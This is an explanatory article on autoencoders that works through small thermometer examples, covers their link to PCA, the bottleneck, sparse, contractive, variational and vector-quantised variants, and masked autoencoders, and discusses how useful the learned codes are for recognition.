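# Autoencoders: learning representations by reconstruction, and their use for denoising, anomaly detection and removing adversarial perturbations

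## What is an autoencoder, and what does it learn?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to output a copy of its own input. Copying alone isn't useful, so designers make the middle of the network shrink the input to a short list of numbers, and the rest of the network must rebuild the whole input from that list. A short list can represent a longer one only if the longer list's entries are related, so a network that copies well has learned regularities in its data. The idea dates to the 1980s, when researchers called it auto-association or identity mapping. Engineers have since used autoencoders to compress data, clean noisy images and sound, and flag unusual readings from machines.

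A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds them up, and usually passes the sum through a fixed curved function such as the sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. In an autoencoder, the layers form two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder g turns an input x, a list of n numbers, into a code z = g(x), a list of d numbers. The decoder h turns the code into a reconstruction x̂ = h(z), which also has n numbers. A code with d smaller than n is called a bottleneck. Some autoencoders have longer codes and rely on penalties or added noise instead.

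The reconstruction error is a distance between the input and its reconstruction. Most people use the mean squared error, which averages the squared differences over the n entries:

L(x, x̂) = (1/n) · [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

Training lowers the average of this error over a set of examples. The weights start at random values. Backpropagation then calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and gradient descent moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Training repeats these two steps many thousands of times.

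Training an autoencoder doesn't require labels. To train a network that tells cats from dogs, somebody has to label each picture, whereas an autoencoder's target is the picture itself. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, call this "a simple trick" for doing without a teacher. Kramer (1991), in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks*, explains why the encoder and decoder have to be trained together. Nobody knows in advance what code the encoder should produce for an input, so it has no target to train on. The decoder has known targets, but its inputs are those same unknown codes. Joined end to end, the two make one network whose input and desired output are both known, and the code in the middle can become whatever helps the network reproduce its input.

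### Data on a diagonal

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, use a data set small enough to work through by hand. It consists of points in a plane whose two coordinates are equal, so they all lie on the diagonal. Each point could be a pair of readings, such as (18, 18) or (2, 2), from two thermometers side by side in a room. The code may hold only one number.

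Suppose the encoder computes the code z = w(x₁ + x₂), where w is the only weight, and the decoder outputs (z, z). If w starts at 0.1 and we train on the point (2, 2), the code is 0.4, the reconstruction is (0.4, 0.4), and the error is 1.6² = 2.56. The slope of the error with respect to w is −12.8, so increasing w reduces the error. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step raises w to 0.228 and lowers the error to about 1.18, and the next lowers it to about 0.55. The weight settles at 0.5, where the code is the average of x₁ and x₂ and the error is zero for every point with x₁ = x₂.

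The point (3, 1) is unlike anything in the training data. Its code is 2 and its reconstruction is (2, 2). Each coordinate is off by 1, so the mean squared error is (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. The code keeps the average of the two readings, which is the position along the diagonal, and discards the difference between them. The points (4, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3) all have the code 2, so any decoder must give them the same reconstruction, which here is (2, 2). For any point, the error is (x₁ − x₂)²/4. It depends only on how much the thermometers disagree, so (1000, 1000) is reconstructed perfectly, however far it lies from every training example.

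An encoder that copied the first thermometer and ignored the second would also have zero error on the diagonal, but it would turn (3, 1) into (3, 3). Training data that lie exactly on the line give no reason to prefer averaging to copying. But if each thermometer has a small, independent error of the same typical size, averaging gives half the expected reconstruction error of copying. So how an autoencoder treats an unfamiliar input can depend on features of the training data that are barely visible in the training error.

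### Linear autoencoders and principal components

The thermometer network is linear, meaning it uses only weighted sums and no curved functions. We can describe exactly what training finds in such networks using a much older statistical method, principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component of a data set is the direction along which the data vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping only the first d components summarizes each data point in d numbers.

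With squared error and d code units, the best linear autoencoder replaces each input with the nearest point in the subspace spanned by the first d principal components. Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, derived the optimal weights by standard linear algebra, without gradient descent. Baldi and Hornik then described the whole error surface on which gradient descent moves.

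Suppose the data has mean zero, the encoder is a matrix B with d rows, and the decoder is a matrix A with d columns, so that x̂ = ABx. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the principal directions (the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix) and λ₁ > … > λₙ > 0 the variances along them. If the columns of U are the first d directions, the best product is AB = UUᵀ. The remaining squared error is λ_{d+1} + … + λₙ, the variance in the directions that the code leaves out. Baldi and Hornik proved that the error surface has no other minimum, local or global. For example, a network that has converged to the second and fifth directions is at a saddle point, where some change to the weights would still reduce the error.

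The theorem determines the product AB but not the two factors, because for any invertible d × d matrix C, the decoder AC and the encoder C⁻¹B give the same reconstructions. The individual code units therefore need not equal the principal components. In the thermometer example, the point (3, 1) has coordinate 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 along the diagonal, but its code is 2. Multiplying the code by ten in the encoder and dividing it by ten in the decoder would give the same reconstructions. With two or more code units, C can also mix the components, so that one unit holds the sum of two components and another their difference. Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end at a fairly random-looking C, and thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had missed the connection with PCA.

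They also showed that the distortion of an input outside the training set is its distance from the subspace. The point (3, 1) lies √2 from the diagonal, so the squared distance is 2, and dividing by the number of coordinates, 2, gives the error of 1 found above.

### What nonlinearity and depth add

Flat subspaces suit only some data. For points (t, t²) on a parabola, with t spread evenly between −1 and 1, the single number t determines each point. But the best straight line through the data is horizontal, at height one third, and leaves a mean squared error of about 0.044. A decoder that could square its input would reconstruct every point exactly from t. Kramer, a chemical engineer, distinguishes the superficial dimension of data, which is the number of measurements in each example, from the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent variables behind them. The parabola has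 superficial dimension two and intrinsic dimension one, but PCA cannot reduce its points to one number each without error.

Bourlard and Kamp found that in a network with a single hidden layer, nonlinear hidden units are "useless" for auto-association. With a linear decoder, every output lies in a flat subspace of d dimensions, whatever the encoder does, and no such subspace fits the data better than the one PCA finds. A sigmoid encoder can at best get close to PCA, by keeping its weighted sums small enough to stay on the nearly straight middle part of the sigmoid.

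Japkowicz, Hanson and Gluck, in *Nonlinear Autoencoding is not Equivalent to PCA*, disputed the lesson many readers had drawn from the 1988 theorem. They showed that autoencoders with nonlinear hidden units behave differently from linear ones and can outperform them, for instance at classification. Their finding is compatible with the theorem, which limits how low the training error can go with a linear decoder. Two networks with similar training error may still treat other inputs very differently.

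To fix this, Kramer put a layer of nonlinear units on each side of the bottleneck. He relied on Cybenko's theorem that one layer of sigmoid units, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The encoder needs one such layer to map the data nonlinearly to the code, and the decoder needs another to map the code back to the data. With the bottleneck, that makes three hidden layers.

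Deeper autoencoders were hard to train. With large starting weights, gradient descent got stuck in poor solutions, and with small ones, the corrections that reached the early layers were tiny. Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006), in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, avoided this by first training one layer at a time. They treated each pair of neighbouring layers as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network of random on-off units that learns which features tend to occur together. The outputs of one machine became the training data for the next. They then unfolded the stack into an encoder and a mirror-image decoder that started with the same weights, and trained the whole network by backpropagation to lower the reconstruction error.

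Their first test used 28 × 28 pixel images of curves, each drawn from three points in the plane, so that six numbers determine all 784 pixels. The encoder's layers had 784, 400, 200, 100, 50, 25 and 6 units. After layer-by-layer pretraining, the network rebuilt new curves almost perfectly. Without pretraining, the same network returned the average training image for every input, even after long training. They then tested handwritten digits and small patches of photographed faces, using codes of 30 numbers for both.

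| Images | Pixels | Code units | Squared error, autoencoder | Squared error, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 784 | 6 | 1.44 | 5.90 (with 18 components) |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 30 | 3.00 | 13.87 |
| Faces | 625 | 30 | 126 | 135 |

The errors are comparable only within a row, since the pixel scales differ. The autoencoder's error is much lower than PCA's on curves and digits, and about 7% lower on faces, where the test pictures showed ten people absent from the training set. Hinton and Salakhutdinov argue that this figure understates the network's advantage, since it recovered more of the fine facial detail that people notice, and that squared pixel error is a poor measure of how alike two pictures look. That weakness also matters when people use the same error to judge whether an input is unusual.

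It is less clear how much of the gain comes from depth itself. On the curves, an encoder with layers of 784, 100, 50, 25 and 6 units did slightly better than a shallower one with layers of 784, 108 and 6, which had about the same number of weights. The advantage disappeared as the number of weights grew, so depth in this experiment mainly reduced the number of weights needed. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) suggests that depth can have this effect because later layers can reuse features that earlier layers have computed, and because the number of paths through a network can grow exponentially with its depth. The layer-by-layer pretraining has mostly gone out of use, since better starting weights and activation functions now let deep autoencoders train directly.

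### The data manifold

A linear autoencoder learns a flat subspace close to the data. A nonlinear one learns a curved surface, usually called the data manifold, which is a thin region of the input space near which real data are supposed to lie. Bengio and colleagues list this among the general assumptions that a learning method can build in, describing it as probability concentrating near regions of far lower dimension than the space around them. They also list the assumption that different classes of object occupy separate manifolds with little data in between.

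The assumption that data lie near a low-dimensional surface is plausible for images. Filling 784 pixels with random grey values almost always produces static. A handwritten 3 can vary in slant, thickness, size and a modest number of other ways, but most changes to its pixels produce something that nobody would write. Still, this is an assumption. The intrinsic dimension of the curve images is known to be six only because Hinton and Salakhutdinov generated them from six numbers. Nobody has such a figure for photographs or bank records, and designers choose the code size largely by trial. Even where the assumption holds, it doesn't establish what a trained network does with an input that lies away from the data.

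Two kinds of such input matter most in practice. An anomaly is an input that differs so much from the normal data that it probably has a different origin, such as a charge for jewellery abroad on a card otherwise used for groceries and train tickets. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. For example, altering the pixels of a foxglove photograph too slightly for anyone to notice could make a plant-recognition app identify the plant as an edible herb.

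The thermometer example shows why an autoencoder seems well suited to handling both anomalies and adversarial perturbations, and where it may fail. The reading (3, 1) is an anomaly, and can be detected by its error of 1. If somebody changes (2, 2) to (2.1, 1.9), the network returns (2, 2), removing the change. But if they change it to (2.1, 2.1), along the diagonal, the network returns (2.1, 2.1) with an error of zero, so the change is neither removed nor detected.

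## What keeps an autoencoder from merely copying its input?

The thermometer network had to fit two readings into a code of one number. If its code could hold two numbers, the encoder could pass both readings on unchanged, with z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂, and the decoder could output them again. The network would then compute the identity function. Its reconstruction error would be zero for (2, 2), but also for (3, 1) and every other pair, so it would have learned nothing about thermometers. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, calls such a network "useless", because an autoencoder should have a low error on inputs like its training data and a high error on most others.

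Measuring error on held-out data, the usual test of a trained network, doesn't detect copying, because the identity function has zero error on that data too. Designers therefore have to prevent copying in advance, by restricting the network or adding a term to its objective. For example, a denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and has to output the clean original, so copying the input would reproduce the corruption. The variants described here leave the input unchanged and restrict the code.

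### What large networks learn without a restriction

A network that can represent the identity function may still learn a different function, because many functions have zero training error and the architecture affects which of them gradient descent finds. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained three networks without bottlenecks to reproduce 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The first had one fully connected layer and the second had ten, with each unit receiving all the outputs of the previous layer. The third was a convolutional network with 20 layers, in which each unit receives only a small patch of the image and units at different positions share the same weights. All three reproduced new digits and blends of two digits, but only the convolutional network returned a rough copy of patterns that weren't digits.

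Convolutional networks trained on a single image of a 7 learned different functions depending on their depth. Those with up to five layers learned to copy their input fairly accurately. A network with 20 layers returned the 7 whatever its input, and networks of intermediate depth behaved like edge detectors.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a single fully connected layer, once trained, reproduces the part of an input that is parallel to the training image and multiplies the rest by its random starting weights. This happens because each step of gradient descent changes only how the weights act along directions present in the training data. The thermometer readings all lie along one direction, so the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose the starting weights are 0.1 and −0.2 for the first output, and 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. The point (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2) and (1, −1). After training,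 the network reproduces (2, 2) and turns (1, −1) into (0.3, 0.2), so it outputs (2.3, 2.2), with an error of about 0.97. The training data had no influence on that error, which would have been close to zero if the starting weights had been close to the identity.

A network can also copy its input and memorise its training examples at the same time. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018) describes networks that come arbitrarily close to the identity function while moving inputs near a training example slightly towards that example. Repeatedly feeding the output back into such a network eventually produces a training example.

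### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck autoencoder minimises the plain reconstruction error L(x, x̂), but its code has only d numbers. Its reconstructions therefore lie on a surface with at most d dimensions, and it loses any variation that takes an input off that surface.

A short code limits the number of dimensions but not, in principle, the amount of information. Suppose the thermometers read from 0 to 99.9 degrees in steps of a tenth. An encoder could write the digits of both readings one after the other, turning (3.0, 1.0) into the single number 030010, and a decoder could split them again. This network would copy every pair, including the anomalies, through a bottleneck of one number. Gradient descent is unlikely to find this solution, because the decoder's output would have to jump back and forth as the code increased, and trained networks are usually much smoother. Still, a bottleneck is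 less certain to prevent copying as the encoder and decoder become more flexible.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder may have more code units than inputs, but only a few of them may be active, meaning clearly different from zero, for any one input. The most direct way to achieve this is to add the sum of the absolute activations, called the L1 norm, to the objective:

L(x, x̂) + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_d|)

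The designer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. The penalty's slope is λ however small an activation is, so it pushes a unit that contributes little to the reconstruction all the way to zero. A penalty on squared activations would leave many small values because its slope shrinks near zero.

Suppose the reconstruction is best when a unit's activation z is 3, and the error grows as (3 − z)². Adding a penalty λ|z| with λ = 0.4 gives (3 − z)² + 0.4|z|, which is smallest at z = 2.8. For a unit whose best value is 0.1, the minimum is at exactly zero. The penalty switches off weak units, but it also shrinks strong ones, which makes the reconstruction slightly too faint.

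A network can reduce the L1 penalty without making its activations any sparser. Halving every activation and doubling the decoder's weights gives the same reconstruction at half the penalty, and the network can repeat this indefinitely. Designers prevent this by fixing the size of the decoder's weights or by making the encoder and decoder share weights.

A k-sparse autoencoder enforces sparsity without a penalty. It calculates all the activations, keeps the k largest, sets the rest to zero, and backpropagates errors only through the units it kept. This avoids shrinkage and lets the designer set the number of active units directly, but the network uses as many units for a photograph of a blank wall as for one of a crowded street. Bengio and colleagues describe other options, such as penalising a unit when its average activation strays from a small target like 0.05.

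With a linear decoder, a sparse code describes each input as a weighted sum of k patterns from a long list. If the list has 1,000 patterns and k is 2, there are 499,500 possible pairs, each spanning a different plane. The reconstructions can lie on any of these planes, whereas PCA's reconstructions all lie on a single flat surface. The network loses any detail that would need more than k patterns. Bengio and colleagues also relay an argument that sparsity discourages copying because, if the network can easily reach only a few configurations of the code, only a few inputs can have a low reconstruction error.

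### Contractive autoencoders

Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, penalised the sensitivity of the code instead of its size. The derivative ∂z_j/∂x_i is the rate at which code unit j changes as input i changes. The table of all these derivatives is the encoder's Jacobian, and the sum of their squares is its squared Frobenius norm. The objective is

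L(x, x̂) + λ Σ (∂z_j/∂x_i)²

where the sum runs over every pair of a code unit and an input. With the penalty alone, the best encoder would give every input the same code. The reconstruction error rules this out, since a decoder can't rebuild different examples from identical codes. The survey *Autoencoders* (2020) describes the two terms as pulling the result in opposite directions.

In the thermometer example, suppose the encoder computes z = ax₁ + bx₂ and the decoder outputs (z, z) as before. The encoder's derivatives are a and b, so the penalty is λ(a² + b²). Any encoder with a + b = 1 reconstructs points on the diagonal perfectly, but copying the first thermometer (a = 1, b = 0) has a penalty of λ, whereas averaging the two (a = b = ½) has a penalty of λ/2. The penalty therefore favors averaging, even when the data lie exactly on the diagonal and reconstruction error is the same for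 both. The average doesn't change when the readings move perpendicular to the diagonal, so the code is sensitive only to changes along it.

The same trade-off occurs in larger networks. The penalty reduces the code's sensitivity in every direction. The reconstruction term counteracts this only in directions where training examples differ from their neighbours, because the decoder cannot reconstruct the examples distinctly without those differences. The code therefore stays sensitive only along the data manifold.

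The network also loses some accuracy along the manifold. If the only training example is (2, 2) and λ is 1, the sum of the two terms is smallest when a + b = 8/9, and the reconstruction is about (1.78, 1.78). A smaller λ reduces this error but also weakens the penalty that makes the network ignore other directions.

This penalty has the same weakness as the L1 penalty, because the encoder can shrink all its codes and the decoder can enlarge them again. Rifai and colleagues prevented this by using the encoder's weights, transposed, as the decoder's weights. They also note that for a linear encoder, whose derivatives are its weights, the penalty equals weight decay, a standard penalty on squared weights. A sigmoid encoder can also reduce its sensitivity by moving its activations close to 0 or 1, where a unit barely responds to small changes in its input. The slope of a sigmoid unit is z_j(1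 − z_j) times the weight, which is 0.25 times the weight at an activation of 0.5 but less than 0.05 times the weight at 0.95.

The trained networks largely did this. On handwritten digits, an average of 86% of the contractive autoencoder's units were below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 50% in a plain autoencoder, and the average Jacobian norm was about 24 times smaller. On small greyscale photographs, Rifai and colleagues ranked the directions in input space by how strongly the code responds to them. The contractive network responded strongly to fewer directions than the other networks, which they took as a sign that it had found a low-dimensional manifold. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true dimension of such photographs. But Bengio and colleagues report that for images, the most sensitive directions look like small shifts and rotations, which one would expect along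 the manifold.

The penalty applies only at the training examples and only to infinitely small changes. To test larger changes, Rifai and colleagues started from held-out examples, moved outwards, and measured the ratio of the distance between codes to the distance between the corresponding inputs. In the contractive network, this ratio rose until the distance between inputs was about the largest between any two training examples, then fell once most units had saturated. So the code is least sensitive to changes close to the data, and the training objective does little to constrain it for distant inputs. A later version, which Bengio and colleagues describe, extends the effect slightly by also penalising differences between the Jacobian at an example and the Jacobian at a random nearby point.

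### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) restricts the code by adding noise to it. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, derived its objective from a model of how the data could be generated. The model first draws a code z from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each number in the code. The decoder then turns z into a distribution p(x|z) over possible inputs. A good decoder makes the training examples probable. But the probability of an example, p(x), is an average of p(x|z) over every possible code, which takes far too long to calculate when the decoder is a neural network.

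The encoder makes the problem manageable by narrowing down which codes could have produced x. Instead of a single code, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each code number. Together they define a normal distribution q(z|x). For any such distribution,

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

E_q is the average over codes drawn from q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, E_q[log q − log p], which measures how much q differs from p. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The last term contains p(z|x), the true distribution of codes given x, which is unknown. Since that term can't be negative, the other two together are never greater than log p(x). Training raises this lower bound, or equivalently minimises

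−E_q[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

*From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) explains that the first term of the variational autoencoder's loss corresponds to the reconstruction error and the second, the KL term, regularises the code. If the decoder's distribution is normal, centred on x̂ with a fixed standard deviation s, the first term is the sum of squared errors divided by 2s², plus a constant. A larger s therefore gives reconstruction errors less weight relative to the KL term.

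To estimate the first term, the network draws a code from q and decodes it. Gradient descent requires the derivatives of the error with respect to μ and σ, but a random draw has no derivative with respect to them. Kingma and Welling solved this by reparameterisation, which *Variational Bayes* (2019) writes out for a single code number as z = μ + σε, where ε is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All the randomness now comes from ε, which does not depend on μ or σ, so z can be differentiated with respect to both. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.6, the code is 1.3, and raising μ by 0.1 raises it to 1.4.

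The KL term needs no sampling. For one code number it is

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, this gives ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) ≈ 0.82 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The KL term alone would move μ to 0 and σ to 1 for every input. The reconstruction term counteracts this by moving the means of different inputs apart and narrowing the distributions around them, so that the decoder can distinguish the inputs.

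Averaged over the data, the KL term is an upper limit on how much information the code carries about the input. It therefore heavily penalizes packing the digits of two readings into one number. The noise would scramble the last digits unless σ were tiny, and a σ of 0.00001 adds at least 11 nats to the KL term.

Because each input occupies a small cloud of codes, neighbouring codes have to decode to similar outputs, and the clouds together tend to fill the region that the prior covers. People can therefore generate new examples by drawing a code from the prior and decoding it. But detail is blurred, because where the clouds of two inputs overlap, the decoder has to give a single output for both, and a weighted average of the two has the lowest expected squared error.

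### Posterior collapse

Sometimes the KL term dominates training, and the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input. The KL term is then zero, but the code is pure noise and the decoder ignores it. Researchers call this posterior collapse, after the distribution q, which approximates the posterior. It can affect the whole code or only some of its numbers.

The point at which a linear VAE collapses on the thermometer data can be calculated exactly. The calculation assumes that readings are measured as deviations from the average temperature and that these deviations have a variance of 1. When the decoder receives the mean code without noise, the best network multiplies each reading on the diagonal by 1 − s²/2. With s = 0.1, it reconstructs (2, 2) as (1.99, 1.99), and with s = 1, as (1, 1). Once s reaches √2, about 1.41, it returns (0, 0) for every input, because encoding any information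 about the temperature would add more nats to the loss than the smaller reconstruction errors would remove.

A collapsed network is also bad at detecting unfamiliar inputs, because its error measures only how far an input lies from the average. In the thermometer example, the normal pair (2, 2) has an error of 4, while the pair (1, −1), in which the thermometers disagree, has an error of 1.

Collapse can also happen when the decoder is very flexible. A decoder that predicts each pixel from the pixels it has already produced may model images well without any code, so using the code increases the KL term but barely improves the reconstruction. Collapse is also a risk early in training, because the decoder hasn't yet learned to use the code and the reconstruction term does little to offset the KL term. Common remedies are to start with a small weight on the KL term and raise it gradually, to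 use a weaker decoder, or to leave the first fraction of a nat of the KL term unpenalised.

### Vector-quantised autoencoders

A vector-quantised autoencoder restricts the code to a finite list of vectors e₁, …, e_K, called the codebook, which it learns during training. The encoder outputs a vector v, the network replaces v with the nearest codebook entry e_k, and the decoder receives only e_k.

Suppose the thermometer encoder outputs the average reading and the codebook contains 0, 10, 20 and 30. The pair (18, 18) becomes 20, and the decoder returns (20, 20), with an error of 4. For the pair (1000, 1000), which the original thermometer network reconstructed perfectly, the decoder now returns (30, 30). The decoder can receive only four codes, so it can produce only four outputs.

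For images, the encoder usually outputs a grid of vectors, and the network looks up each one separately in the codebook. A 32 × 32 grid with a codebook of 512 entries takes 9 bits per position, or 9,216 bits in total. An uncompressed colour image of 128 × 128 pixels takes 393,216 bits, about 43 times as many. The number of possible outputs is still finite, but 512 choices at each of 1,024 positions allow so many that this limit is much less restrictive than the four-entry codebook's.

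Choosing the nearest entry causes a difficulty in training. A tiny change in v usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the derivative is zero and the encoder would receive no corrections. Designers get around this with a straight-through gradient, which means that backpropagation takes the gradient calculated for e_k and applies it to v, as if the two were the same. The objective is

L(x, x̂) + ‖sg(v) − e_k‖² + β‖v − sg(e_k)‖²

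where sg, short for "stop gradient", tells backpropagation to treat the quantity in brackets as a constant. The second term moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. The third keeps the encoder's output close to the chosen entry, with a strength β that the designer sets.

This design avoids the usual cause of posterior collapse. If the prior makes all K entries equally likely and the encoder picks one with certainty, the KL term is ln K for every input, or about 6.24 nats for 512 entries, so the network can't reduce it by ignoring the input. However, a codebook entry that is never the nearest one isn't updated, and the network may end up using only a fraction of the codebook.

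### Choosing a restriction

Every variant has a setting, such as d, k, λ, s or K, that determines how tight the restriction is. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to choosing this setting because loosening the restriction generally lowers the error. Bengio and colleagues warn that larger networks tend to have lower reconstruction errors even on test data. They note that researchers can always judge a code by how well it works for a particular task, but that this can take a lot of extra computation and may not show how useful the code is for other tasks.

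| Variant | Restriction | Structure of the code | What the reconstruction loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Fewer code numbers than inputs | Coordinates on one surface | Variation off the surface |
| Sparse | L1 penalty, or only the k largest activations | A few active units from a long list | Detail that needs many units; with L1, some strength |
| Contractive | Penalty on the encoder's squared derivatives | Sensitive only along the data | Variation across the manifold, and a little along it |
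| Variational | Noise, and a KL penalty towards the prior | Overlapping clouds around the origin | Fine detail, through blurring |
| Vector-quantised | Only codes from a finite list | Discrete symbols | Differences between inputs that share an entry |

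## How useful are the learned codes for other tasks?

A code that reconstructs its input well may be of little use for anything else, so researchers usually test it on a second task, such as naming the object in a picture. The thermometer network's code, the average of two readings, is enough to decide whether to turn on the heating, but it can't show that one thermometer is broken, because the encoder has discarded the difference between the readings.

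### Linear probing and fine-tuning

In linear probing, researchers keep the encoder's weights fixed and train a linear classifier on its codes. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the code numbers for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. Such a simple classifier can succeed only if the encoder has already made the classes easy to separate. In fine-tuning, researchers add a classifier and train the whole network on labelled examples, using the encoder's learned weights only as a starting point.

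The two tests can disagree because a linear classifier misses information that the code holds in a nonlinear form. Suppose the task is to tell whether a room is between 18 and 22 degrees. The average reading is enough to decide this, but a linear classifier with one input can only set one threshold, so it will confuse rooms in that range with either colder or hotter ones. Fine-tuning can also recover information that the frozen code lacks. Given examples in which the first thermometer reads too high, it could move the encoder's weights from (½, ½) towards (1, −1), where the code is the difference between the readings.

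Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy than linear probing on inputs like the labelled examples. But *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports that it can do worse on very different inputs, and proves this for a simplified case in which the original codes are good. Gradient descent changes the encoder only along directions present in the labelled data, so inputs that lie in other directions keep their old codes, while the classifier has adapted to the new ones. Training the linear classifier first and then fine-tuning from there gave better accuracy on both kinds of input.

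### From layer-by-layer pretraining to labels

Around 2006, researchers mainly wanted learned codes because deep classifiers were hard to train. The layer-by-layer method of Hinton and Salakhutdinov also works with plain or sparse autoencoders in place of restricted Boltzmann machines, and *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) lists all three as building blocks proposed in 2006. Bengio and colleagues describe using the finished stack of encoders either to supply inputs to a standard classifier or to provide the starting weights for a deep network that was then trained on labels. Layer-by-layer training with labels also beat having no pretraining, but by less than pretraining without labels did.

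Once deep networks could train without this pretraining, the main remaining reason to use it was a shortage of labels, which large labelled datasets reduced. The best known, ImageNet, has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in its standard version. For many image tasks, it became easier to train a network on ImageNet's labels and then fine-tune it for the task. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) still described pretraining for vision as mainly supervised. By then, language models were instead learning from unlabelled text by predicting missing or upcoming words.

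### Masked autoencoders

Kaiming He and colleagues adapted the missing-word task to images. Their masked autoencoder divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches, removes 75% of them at random, and predicts the missing pixels. It is a denoising autoencoder whose corruption is deletion. BERT, the language model that inspired it, typically hides only 15% of its input. The masked autoencoder hides more because neighbouring patches of an image are so alike that a network could fill small gaps by extending lines and textures. This rarely works when 147 of the 196 patches are missing.

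The encoder is a vision transformer, a network that keeps a list of numbers for each patch and updates every list using the others. The main version, ViT-Large, has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per patch. The encoder receives only the 49 visible patches. A smaller decoder, with 8 layers and 512 numbers per patch, receives their codes plus a placeholder for each missing patch, and outputs pixels. The training error is computed only on the missing patches. When the encoder also received the placeholders, linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 59.6%. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that such an encoder adapts to inputs made up mostly of placeholders, which whole images don't contain.

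They ran both tests on ImageNet and compared the network with MoCo v3, a contrastive method. Contrastive methods train an encoder, without a decoder, to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same image and different codes to different images.

| Training of ViT-Large before the test | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None (labels only, from random weights) | – | 82.6% |
| Masked autoencoder, 800 passes over the data | 73.5% | 84.9% |
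| Masked autoencoder, 1,600 passes | 75.8% | 85.9% |
| MoCo v3 | 77.6% | 84.1% |

MoCo v3 does better than the masked autoencoder in the linear probe and worse after fine-tuning. Most of the masked autoencoder's deficit in the linear probe seems to come from information that its code holds in nonlinear form. Retraining half of the encoder's last layer, which amounts to adding a small nonlinear classifier to a frozen encoder, raised the 800-pass model's accuracy from 73.5% to 79.1%. Retraining the whole layer raised it to 81.0%, which is higher than MoCo v3's accuracy with the same retraining.

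Decoder depth also affects the two tests differently. With one decoder layer instead of eight, linear-probe accuracy dropped by 8 points, to 65.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy barely changed. He and colleagues explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in producing pixels. If the decoder has too few layers, the encoder does part of this work and its codes become less suited to recognition, though fine-tuning can undo this.

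### Does reconstruction favour the wrong features?

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that the reconstruction objective itself causes the problem. Squared error depends mostly on the directions in which pixels vary most. A slightly wrong shade across a whole sky can add more error than a missing beak, though the beak is far more useful for identifying the bird. The broken thermometer is a small example of the same problem, since the difference between the readings varies little but is the only thing that reveals the fault.

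To test this, they computed the principal components of TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs. They kept only the top components, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and trained and tested a classifier on the filtered images. It reached 45% accuracy. With only the bottom components, which explain 20% of the variance, it reached 55%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the two sets overlap.) The bottom components also did better in most of the other data sets. The exceptions were images without backgrounds, where the object itself varies most.

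An autoencoder with a long enough code can also learn the low-variance components, but it learns them last. The variance of natural images falls exponentially from one component to the next, and Balestriero and LeCun found that training slows accordingly. This would explain why the masked autoencoder's linear-probe accuracy was still rising after 1,600 passes, while MoCo v3's leveled off after about 300.

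Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how useful a code will be for other tasks. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, autoencoders with the same reconstruction error ranged from 50% to almost 90% in classification accuracy. The more accurate ones were trained with a classifier attached to the code, so the encoder had to produce codes that worked for both reconstruction and classification. Adding the classifier did not change the reconstruction error on training or test images, but it does require labels, which a standard autoencoder does not need.

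Corrupting the input can make the codes more useful without needing labels, but the benefit depends on the corruption. Balestriero and LeCun calculated how well a linear classifier can do with the codes of the best linear denoising autoencoder. Masking parts of the input improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On images of Arabic digits, where reconstruction and recognition already favour similar features, masking lowered accuracy unless the masked patches were single pixels. The best patch size also varied between data sets and is hard to choose without labels.

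Adding Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by an independent random amount, made no difference. Noise of variance σ² adds σ² to the variance in every direction. The benefit of keeping a principal component of variance λ in the code then falls from λ to λ²/(λ + σ²). This still increases with λ, so the components stay in the same order and the autoencoder keeps the same ones. It only rescales them, and a linear classifier can undo the rescaling.

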